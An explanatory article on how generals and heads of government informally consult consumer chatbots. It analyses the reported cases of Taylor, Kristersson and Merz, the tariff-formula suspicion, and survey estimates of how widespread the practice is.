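# Informal use of consumer chatbots by senior officers and political leaders

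## What counts as informal chatbot use by a leader

Some generals and heads of government ask AI chatbots about their work on a phone or laptop, without going through their staff. The practice became widely known in 2025, when a US Army general in South Korea and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, each said publicly that he did this. Other politicians have since described something similar.

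How much such a remark matters depends on details it usually leaves out. What did the leader type, and into which program? Do many other leaders do the same? How does a private chat compare with staff advice, or with the crisis simulations in which researchers ask a language model to choose a military response? Is the advice independent, or does the chatbot repeat the leader's own opinion? What information leaves the office? Which rules apply to officers, which apply to ministers, and does anyone keep a record? If leaders are going to use chatbots anyway, how should they do it? Answering any of these questions requires some understanding of how a chatbot works and a definition of informal use that can be applied to real cases.

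### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot answers by continuing from the prompt, which is the text the user types. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model behind ChatGPT predicts a likely next word, adds it, and repeats the step. (Strictly, it predicts "tokens", which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) In OpenAI's example, "Instead of turning left, she turned" could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The choice involves some randomness, so a leader who asks the same question again may get a different answer.

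The ability to predict comes from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The result is a very large set of numbers that reflect patterns in the material. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the training text. So when a chatbot working from training alone states what a treaty contains, it composes a sentence that fits those patterns rather than consulting a stored copy. The sentence is often true, but a false one reads just as smoothly. Such errors are usually called "hallucinations".

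The same experts found that leading systems still sometimes produced false information and gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science but does not supply private facts that the model never received.

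The facts in a chatbot's answer can come from its training, a web search, or the user. OpenAI trains its models on the open internet, material from partners, and what users and human trainers provide, and says it does not intentionally collect pages behind paywalls. Unpublished cabinet papers and intelligence assessments should not be in the training data. ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question calls for current information, and OpenAI warns in *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that the results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

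The user's input includes more than the latest prompt. With the memory feature on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. An aide who retypes the leader's question from another account may therefore get a different answer and may not be able to tell why.

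When the decisive facts are not public, the chatbot has only what the leader gives it. Its advice will be generic unless the leader types in enough of those facts to make it useful, and doing that on a public chatbot service sends official information out of the office.

### Consumer and approved chatbots

A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or the French service Le Chat, that a person uses through an account anyone can sign up for, not one supplied by their institution. An approved chatbot is one that the institution has cleared for its staff, with stated limits on the information they may enter. The US military offers such chatbots on a platform called GenAI.mil.

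Brand names are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is a consumer or an enterprise product. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for government staff, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, distinguishes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an enterprise product that some agencies use, from Microsoft Copilot, a public web tool. ChatGPT also comes in both forms. Britain's Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants the enterprise version, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. A news story that an official "used ChatGPT" therefore doesn't establish whether the official's institution provided the tool.

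The account also affects what the program can do. In an organisation's workspace, web search depends on the settings and the user's role, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Some workspaces search web content stored by OpenAI instead of the live web, as OpenAI explains in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. Two officials can therefore ask ChatGPT the same question and get answers based on different material.

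Institutions define approved use differently. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that at Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which tool staff may use. Staff may enter only unofficial and non-sensitive official material into public tools, so use of a public tool can be approved. Irish departments also restrict the task. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. Neither kind of rule determines whether a colleague reads a chatbot's answer before it influences a decision.

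### Three tests

For leaders, informal use means consulting a chatbot about official matters outside the institution's procedure for preparing, checking and recording advice. Public administration researchers use a related term, "shadow use". AOC's *From scattered experimentation to strategic adoption*, a Catalan public body's summary of a European Commission report, applies it to public servants who use commercial tools, often without formal approval or guidelines. That usage focuses on the tool, whereas three tests for informal use focus on the procedure.

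The first thing to check is who owns the account. If it belongs to the institution, the institution probably limits what the user may enter, and someone may be able to retrieve the exchange later. If it belongs to the leader, the institution normally has to ask the leader for the exchange.

Whether use counts as informal also depends on whether another person with some responsibility for the decision reads both the prompt and the answer while there is still time to object. A server log that nobody opens does not meet this test, nor does a memo that repeats the chatbot's conclusion without the question that produced it. A second reader may catch sycophancy (a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want) and automation bias (a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). Undisclosed use also makes it harder to reconstruct later how officials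 formed a decision, as Apolitical's *Shadow AI in government* points out.

The remaining test is whether the chatbot's answer can affect an official decision. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch issued in 2026, has the best available version of this test. It asks whether the output could influence the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, or the justification for a recommendation. The use counts if the output could influence any one of these, and doubtful cases probably count too. Copying data from documents into a table normally wouldn't count, though someone should still check the figures.

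This definition is broad, and Helming and Marsh have a good reason for it. They imagine an official who asks for the best way to reduce city traffic. One answer is congestion charges, as the most efficient solution. Another is more public transport, because it serves all income levels. Both answers are factually defensible and would pass a fact-check, but each assumes a particular meaning of "best".

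A leader's chatbot use is informal when an answer could affect an official decision and nobody else responsible for that decision sees the exchange. If the answer cannot affect an official decision, the use hardly matters here. Using a personal account makes it likely that nobody else will see the exchange, but does not guarantee it. A minister who forwards the whole conversation to the officials preparing the decision has brought it back into the procedure, even if using the account broke some other rule.

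Five invented cases:

| Case | Account | Who else sees the exchange | Possible effect on a decision | Informal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general asks for books on leadership | Personal | Nobody | Remote | Hardly |
| A prime minister asks what other countries did about a housing shortage | Personal | Nobody | Shapes the options | Yes |
| A minister pastes in a draft law and asks for its weak points | Personal | Nobody | Direct | Yes |
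| An aide asks for a livelier version of a speech | Personal | Colleagues see the speech only | Usually slight | Borderline |
| An officer asks an approved tool which of two plans is better | Institution's | Nobody | Direct | Yes |

The general's case would change if he asked how to deal with a particular subordinate, because that is a command decision rather than a request for a reading list. Answering the prime minister's question means choosing which countries to mention, though it sounds like routine research and is the use people are most likely to accept without objection. If the answer describes three countries that all subsidised building, a fourth that changed its planning law may never come up in the meeting. The minister with the draft law has the same problem, and has also sent an outside company a text that may be confidential.

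A rule about tools would miss an officer who gets a recommendation from a chatbot without breaking any rule on where information may go. No planner or lawyer has seen the recommendation, and if he presents it as his own judgement, his staff will argue with the conclusion without knowing where it came from. He can easily fix this by showing the exchange to the people comparing the plans.

In November 2026, a fellow train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make it "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*, 2026). Downing Street replied that the aide had sought feedback on an existing draft, and the Press Association reported that none of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the final text (New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly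 all his own work*, 2026). If that is right, ChatGPT did not affect any decision. A speech that announces a policy would deserve closer scrutiny, because making a promise more emotive can also expand what is promised.

### Distance from a decision

Uses that pass the same tests can still differ greatly in importance, so it helps to sort them by how much the leader still has to decide after reading the answer. A health minister considering whether to close a small hospital might ask a chatbot to make the announcement clearer, which is help with wording, or ask how other countries staff small hospitals, which is background. She might also ask what she could do instead of closing it, which is a request for options, or whether she should close it, which is a request for a recommendation.

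Most of the uses that politicians have described fall towards the far end of the range. The Scottish MP Graham Leadbitter wrote that AI helps him with speeches by sifting dense reading and giving him a basis to work from, as Min reported in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* He is using it for both wording and background. Kristersson's habit of asking whether his government should think the complete opposite is closer to asking for options.

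There is no proof that a chatbot's recommendation has become policy, but one suspected case is much discussed. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which describes the case, concedes that the suspicion is unprovable. The figures would match whether an official had copied a chatbot or used a crude formula already in circulation.

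The ordering has two weak points. Deciding on a draft law means deciding on its wording, so a request to tidy a clause can affect the law more than a request for advice. Conversations also move from one kind of use to another. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he gives a chatbot his unstructured thoughts and asks it to put them in order and add two or three ideas, usually over four or five rounds. That request combines help with presentation and help with options. It is safer to classify a conversation by the closest it came to the decision than by how it began.

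### What the evidence is made of

Wildberger's case also shows how unreliable the evidence is. He said that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. AlgorithmWatch then sent his ministry a freedom of information request, and the ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. The two statements could both be true if using a chatbot to structure his thoughts falls outside that function, but AlgorithmWatch finds that hard to believe.

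Most of what the public knows about leaders' chatbot habits comes from remarks in interviews, sometimes with a press officer's explanation. Denials also rest on such remarks. Liz Kendall, when she was Britain's technology secretary, told the BBC that "I use AI personally rather than at work". Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) repeats the remark. Outsiders have little means of checking where she drew the boundary. A leader's remark is decent evidence that he or she uses a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how often, and it seldom shows whether an answer changed anything.

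There is little evidence from other sources. One example is the train photograph. Another is a set of seven questions that Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, put to a chatbot, which *New Scientist* obtained through a freedom of information request. He asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Even the Kyle release doesn't show what he did with the answers.

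## Checking the reported cases: a US general, a Swedish prime minister and a German chancellor

A leader's remark about a chatbot usually passes through several people before the public reads it. A reporter picks out a sentence, a second outlet rewrites the story, and an editor adds a headline. A press officer may then respond to the headline rather than the remark, so the original wording is worth checking. Anyone can check William Taylor's because the US military published a transcript. Ulf Kristersson's case rests on one short quotation that many outlets shared, and only fragments are available for Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor.

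### Maj. Gen. William Taylor

Taylor spoke to reporters in October 2025 at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army. The transcript, U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), is dated 12 October, but DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, a first-hand report, places the session on Monday, which was the 13th. Taylor was acting commander of Eighth Army, which comprises all the US Army's forces on the Korean Peninsula. The session lasted about half an hour, and the announced topics were readiness, modernisation and longer tours of duty. Someone the transcript does not name asked three questions in a row about AI.

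| What the reporter asked | What Taylor answered | Whose use of AI he described |
|---|---|---|
| For examples of AI, drones and autonomy that suit Korea | AI helps with predictions about supplies and intelligence, and with routine writing such as weekly reports | Eighth Army's |
| Whether he uses generative AI as a commander and, "more importantly", where the technology gaps are | Technology changes fast, his team and South Korean units share lessons, and he wants to make better decisions, "not faster, but at the right time" | Nobody's in particular |
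| What he asks generative AI and chatbots | He and "chat" have become "really close lately", and he is trying to build models "to help all of us" make decisions | His own |

Taylor described his own use of a chatbot only in the last answer. He said he had been asking about leadership, particularly how people make decisions "in our own individual lives". His closing example was how he makes "personal decisions" that affect "not only me but my organization" and its readiness.

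It is unclear what the general meant. He may have been preparing a training session for his soldiers on thinking before they act, and wanted help with a simple scheme they could remember. His mention of individual lives suggests this reading, in which "models" would mean ways of thinking, not software. Or he may have wanted help with his own decisions, which affect other people because he is in command, as the phrase "how do I make decisions" suggests. It is also unclear whether he meant one soldier or several, since DefenseScoop quotes him as working on this with "my soldiers" and the transcript has "my soldier". He did not mention a plan, an operation or any particular decision, and he did not use the name ChatGPT or the phrase "military decisions".

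It is unclear which program the general meant by "Chat". DefenseScoop took it as slang for any chatbot, from the habit of opening a prompt with "Hey, Chat", but many people also use "Chat" to mean ChatGPT. The lower-case "chat" in the transcript doesn't resolve the question, because whoever typed it was also guessing and made errors elsewhere, such as writing "FLARA" for FLRAA, the Army's planned assault aircraft.

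Some of the coverage was much more definite. Wilkins, in *Top US Army General Says He's Letting ChatGPT Make Military Decisions*, credited Business Insider with the first report and inserted the letters GPT after "Chat" in Taylor's quotation. According to the article, Taylor uses ChatGPT to "help make" military and personal decisions, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. Taylor never said that he let a program decide anything. Wilkins supported the claim with the sentence "As a commander, I want to make better decisions." In the transcript, that sentence is part of Taylor's answer about technology gaps, before anyone had asked him what he types into a chatbot. The mistake is partly excusable, because the reporter had just asked whether he used generative AI in his command role, and someone in the room could have heard the sentence as a reply to that.

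Wilkins also described Taylor as the top US military official in Korea, but Taylor led only Eighth Army, the Army's part of the American force there. A four-star general commands the whole force. Taylor had been Eighth Army's acting commander since August and handed over to Lt. Gen. Joseph Hilbert on 23 October, according to the U.S. Army's *Hilbert assumes command of Eighth Army in South Korea* (2025). An acting commander expects to be replaced, so the handover ten days after the roundtable is not evidence of a reprimand.

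Calmer reports could also be wrong. heise online's *AI in the US Military* says that Taylor uses chatbots for weekly reports and analyses, but he had mentioned weekly reports while explaining what his command does with AI. The German article credited him with a personal use he had not claimed, an error that is easy to miss because it doesn't sound alarming.

About a week after the roundtable, Eighth Army answered questions from Blaze Media, an American conservative outlet. In the outlet's article *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, Jungwon Choi, the command's media relations chief, said Taylor used AI tools only "in a learning and exploratory capacity", not for personnel, operational or command decisions. Choi said Taylor had experimented with publicly available tools to understand how they work and what safeguards they need, and had also explored language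 models approved by Army headquarters. The Army did not answer when asked whether "Chat" was ChatGPT.

The Army's denial is a credible reply to the headlines, and nothing in the transcript contradicts it, but it does not fully address what Taylor said. He had talked about using AI for *personal* decisions, and Choi denied that he used it for *personnel* decisions, such as postings and promotions, which Taylor had not claimed. The mismatch is probably an accident, because "personnel" is such an ordinary word in a military press office.

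The word "exploratory" also fits badly. Someone exploring a tool wants to find out what it can do, but Taylor's stated purpose was to build something that would help other people make decisions, and "really close lately" sounds like a habit even if he meant it as a joke. It is hard to see how a general's decision that affects his organisation and its readiness could be separate from his command decisions. The training-session reading removes most of this difficulty, because a scheme for soldiers' private choices is not a command decision. Choi did not say that this was what Taylor meant, though he could have.

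Taylor had used chatbots, at least some of them public, and had asked about leadership and decision-making. It is not publicly known which account he used for those questions or whether anyone else read the answers. This was informal use in the sense that matters here if he was asking about a choice that would affect his command and kept the exchange to himself, but hardly so if the chatbot was helping him prepare a lesson.

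### Ulf Kristersson

Kristersson made his remark in an interview that the Swedish business newspaper *Dagens industri* published on 3 August 2025 (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He said that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He gave two examples of what he asks: "What have others done?" and "should we think the complete opposite?" He named two tools, ChatGPT and Le Chat, and said that his colleagues also used AI in their everyday work (Min, 2025).

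Kristersson asks for two different kinds of help. With "What have others done?" he asks for facts, and an official could check the answer in an afternoon against what other governments published. Checking for a country that the chatbot left out would take longer. With "Should we think the complete opposite?" he asks for an argument. The chatbot can't answer without knowing what the government currently thinks, so Kristersson has to type that in. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether the resulting argument is any good, because a fact-check can't establish that.

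Only one of the two is clearly a second opinion, if the term means advice that people seek to test a view they already hold. A prime minister who asks what other countries did about a problem before forming a view is getting a first opinion, and it may determine which options he later considers normal.

The headlines exaggerated Kristersson's words less than Taylor's. Danh wrote that Kristersson turns to ChatGPT "for decisions", which the quotation does not support. Min wrote that he wanted a second opinion on "how to run the country". This is not false, since a prime minister's questions are about running the country, but it suggests that he hands the whole subject over to ChatGPT. Both of his examples are requests for material to think about.

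Two Swedish academics criticised him for different reasons. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned about putting sensitive information into such tools. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to the consultation itself. She told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that AI cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and reflects the views of the people who built it. She also thought relying on it for simple things would lead to overconfidence. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* takes its title from her most quoted line.

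The prime minister's spokesman responded that "sensitive information is not used", in the wording that UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, took from the *Guardian*. This answers Fischer-Hübner but does not address Dignum's objection, since a chatbot can mislead a prime minister about housing policy without receiving a secret. Outsiders also cannot check the assurance, and Kristersson's own office judges what counts as sensitive.

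There is a good defence of what he described. People around a prime minister have reasons not to contradict him. They may want promotion, have helped to write the policy, or not want to reopen an argument the coalition has just settled. A leader who looks for the opposite case is doing what management books have recommended for decades. The civil servants, party advisers and old friends whom prime ministers consult are also unelected.

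That last point doesn't fully answer Dignum's objection. When an adviser persuades a prime minister, the cabinet can ask the adviser what she said and why, and journalists can find out who pays her. Only the user has the text of a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot will give the next person who asks a somewhat different one. The defence justifies looking for opposing arguments, but it does much less to justify doing so alone. It also assumes that the chatbot does oppose the user, which needs testing.

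By his own description, Kristersson comes closer to informal use than Taylor does. He asks for second opinions, which would be pointless if they could not affect his decisions. He did not say whether he shows the chatbot's answers to his officials. If he takes its counter-argument to a meeting and asks the housing ministry to rebut it, the practice is close to ordinary staff work with an unusual source. He also gave no example of a policy that changed as a result, and his quoted remarks don't mention one that stayed the same.

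### Friedrich Merz

Merz used AI on the text of a law, which is closer to a formal decision than anything Taylor or Kristersson described. The law, the Aktivrente ("active pension"), lets employees who work past the statutory retirement age earn up to €2,000 a month free of income tax, according to Germany's finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2025). AlgorithmWatch quotes Merz as saying he had tried a tool on this project and that "it was astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording".

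That quotation alone suggests that the tool did well, but Particle.news' *Merz Says He Is Testing AI for Government Work*, an undated machine-written summary of a report by the German news agency dpa, also mentions an omission. Merz said he was trying an AI system on his own computer and had asked it to suggest changes to the Income Tax Act. He found the suggestions surprisingly concrete, but they did not take account of a recent amendment. He announced no plan to introduce such tools across the ministries.

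Neither account names the tool. "His own computer" could mean a private laptop or the machine on his desk in the Chancellery, and either could run a consumer chatbot or an approved one. The summary's title, "Testing AI for government work", suggests a programme, but Merz described one person trying something out on one bill.

The date is uncertain. Particle.news places the remark during an official visit to Baden-Württemberg, and Merz was there on 21 October 2025 to break ground for an AI park in Heilbronn. But the official text of his speech that day, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz* (Merz, 2025), covers Edison's light bulb, research spending and AI data centres, and contains nothing about his own computer. He may have told the story elsewhere on the same trip or on another visit, so 21 October is only a reasonable guess.

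If the guess is right, it matters when Merz used the chatbot. The finance ministry's draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur steuerlichen Förderung von Arbeitnehmerinnen und Arbeitnehmern im Rentenalter* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2025), dates from 9 October, and the ministry asked the cabinet to approve the bill on 15 October. By the time Merz spoke, the government's lawyers had finished their text. He may have compared the chatbot's version with theirs, which would also explain how he noticed what was missing. In that case the chatbot had no part in the bill that went to the cabinet. He could equally have used it weeks earlier, while officials were still writing, and as chancellor he would have been in a strong position to suggest its wording. There is no evidence that any of that wording entered the law.

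The error Merz reported is typical. A German bill that changes an existing law first identifies the version it is changing, then gives instructions for the edit, such as inserting a new item after a certain number in a certain section. The German finance ministry cited an amending law of 14 July 2025 as the latest change to the Income Tax Act. It is not known whether this is the law that Merz's tool missed. A chatbot working from an older version of the act could give the new item a number already in use, or amend a sentence that no longer existed. The proposed clause would still read well, and only someone comparing it with the current text of the act would see the problem.

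In Merz's case, somebody noticed a mistake about which version of a law was in force. Merz, to his credit, said so publicly, which is more than either of the other two leaders offered. Someone therefore checked the answer in at least one respect, but that doesn't show he would have caught a policy mistake as readily, and a chatbot's draft can contain both kinds. Where a tax exemption starts and who qualifies for it are political choices, but in a draft clause they look like technical wording.

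The Chancellery has been less forthcoming since. In June 2026 a reporter asked the deputy government spokesman, Steffen Meyer, how much AI there was in the chancellor's speeches. Meyer replied that the chancellor's words were the chancellor's words, and gave much the same answer when asked about the speechwriters, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *KI-Anteil in Merz-Reden unklar*. That answer would be true of any speech Merz delivered, whether a person or AI wrote it. AlgorithmWatch had also requested Merz's prompts under freedom of information law, and the Chancellery's reply was overdue when the group published its research.

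The question to Meyer followed reports that Mario Voigt, state premier of Thuringia, had used AI-generated material in several speeches. A written enquiry that month found that the Chancellery and the federal ministries had no common practice on AI in speeches and texts (Unternehmen-Heute, *Kanzleramt und Ministerien*). The digital ministry, despite its denial in February, now conceded that AI had helped with some of Karsten Wildberger's texts (Spielkamp, 2026, *KI in der Politik*).

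Kristersson and Merz may not be the only European heads of government who consult chatbots. Both raised the subject themselves, or at least answered freely when someone else did. Reporters could easily miss a leader who uses chatbots but never mentions it.

### A formula and a photograph

In two other well-known cases the leader said nothing about a chatbot, and other people drew the connection.

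The tariffs that the Trump administration announced on 2 April 2025 had odd rates, some of them very high for poor countries that buy little from the United States. The formula that observers worked out is short, and it reproduces most of them:

tariff rate = ½ × (US imports from the country − US exports to it) ÷ US imports from the country

If the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and exports $40 billion to it, the deficit is $60 billion, or 60% of imports, and half of that gives a tariff of 30%. Countries with results below 10%, including negative results, got 10%. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a version with two more terms, for how strongly buyers and prices respond to a tariff. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they did not change the result.

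When people asked chatbots about trade deficits, the answers that contained this formula usually came with a warning that it was simplistic. AlgorithmWatch wrote that the administration seems to have applied such answers anyway, but conceded that this cannot be proved.

The match is weak evidence because the formula is so simple. Anyone who wants one number per country that grows with the trade deficit will probably divide the deficit by something, and imports are the obvious choice. To take invented figures, suppose an observer thought, before seeing the rates, that there was a 20% chance that an official had taken the method from a chatbot. If a match was 90% likely in that case, and 60% likely if a hurried economist had worked out the formula by hand, the match raises the 20% to only about 27%. If the formula were one that nobody would think of unaided, the 60% would be close to zero and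 the match would be very strong evidence.

The timing weakens the case further, because people put the question to the chatbots after the announcement, when they already knew which answer they were looking for. By then, a chatbot with web search could also have found the formula in the news. A dated conversation from March 2025 on an official's account would settle the matter, and testimony from someone who prepared the figures might too. Without either, the evidence shows only that an official could have used a chatbot.

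Unlike the tariff case, where there is an output but no prompt, the photograph of Andy Burnham's aide on a train in November 2026 shows a prompt but no visible effect on the speech. It is good evidence that the aide used ChatGPT on the speech, but it does not show whether Burnham knew, who supplied the account, or whether the aide had used the program at an earlier stage.

Downing Street's mention of an existing draft fits the wording of the prompt, since "more emotive" implies that there was already a text. The report that none of the suggestions survived is harder to assess, because checking it would require comparing the speech with the whole conversation, and the passenger photographed only a screen. Prime ministers have long had help with speeches, and Burnham could have plenty of it and still write most of his own, as Downing Street says he does. Whether or not any suggestions survived,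 it was an aide who used the chatbot, so this case alone does not justify listing Burnham among leaders who consult chatbots.

### How to read the next report

The same few mistakes recur in these stories, and a reader can catch most of them in half an hour.

1. Find the fullest version of the remark, and read the question that came before it. A sentence about technology in general can look like a confession once it stands next to a sentence about chatbots.
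2. Check who the subject of each sentence is. "We use AI for reports" describes an organisation, and may well refer to an approved tool.
3. Look inside the quotation marks for inserted letters and for sentences joined from different answers. If the leader did not name the program, treat the name as the reporter's guess.
4. Take the verb from the leader. Asking, trying, drafting and deciding are different acts, and headlines tend to move towards deciding.
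5. Trace the articles back to their source. Ten stories in five languages may rest on one interview, in which case they count as one piece of evidence, and each translation is another chance for the meaning to shift.
6. Put the dates in order. A chatbot that a leader consulted after the decision cannot have influenced it, though it may influence how he defends it.
7. Set the official denial beside the original words and mark what it leaves out. An assurance about secret information says nothing about influence, and a denial that AI *makes* decisions is compatible with a leader asking it for advice every morning.
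8. Where nobody has admitted anything, ask how likely the same evidence would be if no chatbot had been involved. If the answer is "quite likely", the story is still only a suspicion.
9. Write down what is missing: the prompt, the account, anyone else who read the answer, and what happened next. Then put those questions to the leader's office in writing, one at a time, so that a refusal to answer any of them is visible.

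## Estimating how common the practice is

The reported cases cannot show how many leaders consult chatbots, because they include only those who mentioned it or were caught. An estimate requires asking everyone in a group. The best example so far is from Lithuania, where the public broadcaster LRT surveyed the cabinet in March 2026 and reported that 10 of its 15 members used AI tools in their work.

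### Ten of fifteen ministers

LRT's survey reached English-language readers through Ground News' *Ten Cabinet Members Use Artificial Intelligence Tools in Their Work* (2026), which summarises a story about it by the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt. The summary names four of the ten, the ministers for the environment, the economy and innovation, finance, and national defence (Robertas Kaunas), but does not give the survey questions or name the tools. Lithuania has 14 ministries, so the 15 must include the prime minister, but it is unclear from the summary whether the prime minister was one of the ten. AlgorithmWatch cites the survey as evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas and organise information. This use is closer to advice than correcting spelling is, but the citation doesn't show how many of the ten use chatbots this way.

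It is also unclear whether the other five ministers said no. If three of them never replied, the rate among those who did was 10 of 12, or 83%.

The figure of 10 of 15 (67%) has no sampling error as a description of that one cabinet, because it covers every member. It is uncertain as an estimate for ministers elsewhere. If the 15 were a random sample of similar ministers, the exact 95% interval would run from about 38% to 88%. At a true rate of 38%, a sample of 15 would contain ten or more users only 2.5% of the time, and at 88% it would contain ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with chatbot use by well under half of ministers or by almost nine in ten.

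Even this interval is too narrow, because members of one cabinet share a prime minister, a set of rules and probably some advice on which program to try. Statisticians allow for such likeness by dividing the sample size by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of people in the group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for strangers to 1 for people who all answer identically. With a modest ρ of 0.1, which is only an assumption, the 15 ministers carry about as much information as six independent ones. If four of six ministers said yes, the interval would run from 22% to 96%. And nobody picked Lithuania at random from the world's governments.

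The cabinet has also changed since then, with a new one under Mindaugas Sinkevičius taking office on 14 July 2026 (Skėrytė, 2026, *Seimas approves Sinkevičius’ government program, new cabinet sworn in*).

The share of Lithuanian ministers who use AI, ten of 15, is similar to the share among other Lithuanians. 15min's *6 iš 10 jau naudojasi DI* covers a survey in which six in ten respondents used AI. LRT's *Nearly 70% of Lithuanian teachers use AI at work, prompting new guidelines* (2026) reports a higher share among teachers. If each minister had a 60% chance of being a user, a cabinet of 15 would contain ten or more users about 40% of the time. The result therefore doesn't suggest that Lithuanian ministers differ much from their voters in their use of AI.

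The European average is much lower. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of workers used AI at work, based on a survey of more than 70,000 people. But that average includes many jobs that involve little reading or writing, which make up most of a minister's work.

### From "AI tools" to private advice

A minister who "uses AI tools" may be translating letters or using a tool her ministry gave her. In June 2026, the British business minister Kate Dearden told parliament that her department provides ministers and special advisers with secure tools such as Microsoft Copilot and DBT Assist (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). A minister who used only those would count as a user of AI tools without ever using a consumer chatbot.

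Estimating how many of the ten Lithuanian ministers privately consult a consumer chatbot about decisions requires three more percentages, none of which are in the published result. The low and high values below are guesses, chosen to avoid absurd extremes. Each percentage applies to the ministers remaining after the row above.

| Step | Low guess | Ministers left | High guess | Ministers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
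| Uses AI tools at work | | 10 | | 10 |
| Uses a consumer chatbot | 40% | 4 | 90% | 9 |
| Asks it things that could affect a decision | 50% | 2 | 80% | 7.2 |
| Shows the exchange to nobody else responsible for the decision | 50% | 1 | 90% | 6.5 |

The estimate ranges from one minister to six or seven, or 7% to 43% of the cabinet. Because it is calculated by multiplying shares, moderate uncertainty about each share makes the result very uncertain. Reducing that uncertainty would require better questions, not a bigger sample. Even on the high guesses, a headline saying that two-thirds of ministers take private advice from chatbots would be wrong.

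Small changes in a question can also determine whether the same person counts as a user. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used ChatGPT, Claude or any other popular chatbot "for ministerial business" since his appointment in September 2025, according to the freedom of information reply that Tech.eu reported. That may well be true, but he could still use a chatbot in his own time to think through an upcoming meeting. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, would count as a heavy user or a non-user depending on whether the survey used his own wording or his ministry's. In a cabinet of 15, reclassifying one person changes the result by almost seven percentage points.

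Estimates also depend on the period a survey asks about. 15min's *Lietuviai vis dažniau naudojasi DI* reports that 48.3% of Lithuanian residents had used ChatGPT or another AI tool in the past seven days, compared with the six in ten who "use AI" in the other survey. The samples differ, which may explain part of the gap, but some people who say they use AI evidently don't use it every week.

### Surveys of officials

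Researchers have surveyed far more officials than ministers. *What factors influence perceived AI adoption by public managers?* covers 576 public managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden. According to BABL AI's *European Commission Highlights Generative AI’s Transformative Role in Public Sector*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that 30% of public managers already used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The brief probably drew on the same survey.

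If those 576 managers were a random sample, the 95% interval around 30% would run from about 26% to 34%, much narrower than a sample of fifteen ministers could give. The researchers describe the sample as diverse in age, job level and size of organisation, which helps but does not make it random. The figure is from 2024, and chatbot use has grown a lot since then, so it is best read as a minimum for today's managers. It does not measure use among cabinet ministers.

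*GenAI in the shadows*, by Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, reports on a large survey of public managers in seven EU countries. A "substantial minority" used generative AI for their own work or planned to, often for help with writing. Much of this use was on the employee's own initiative, without a policy from the organisation. The figure overstates current use because it includes people who only planned to use the tools, and help with writing seldom bears directly on a decision. But the survey shows that informal adoption is common among people who run public bodies. The researchers planned to collect more data in 2026.

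Other work on undocumented use describes the practice but gives no percentages. Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Combetto, in *A Silent Partner*, call "autonomous and often undocumented use" of generative AI in public administrations "already widespread", a passage that AlgorithmWatch quotes. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, drew on interviews, case studies and earlier literature. They found individual employees using commercial tools to draft, summarise, learn, write code and analyse. Interviews can show how people use chatbots and why they keep quiet about it, but not what share of officials do this, because the researchers choose whom to interview.

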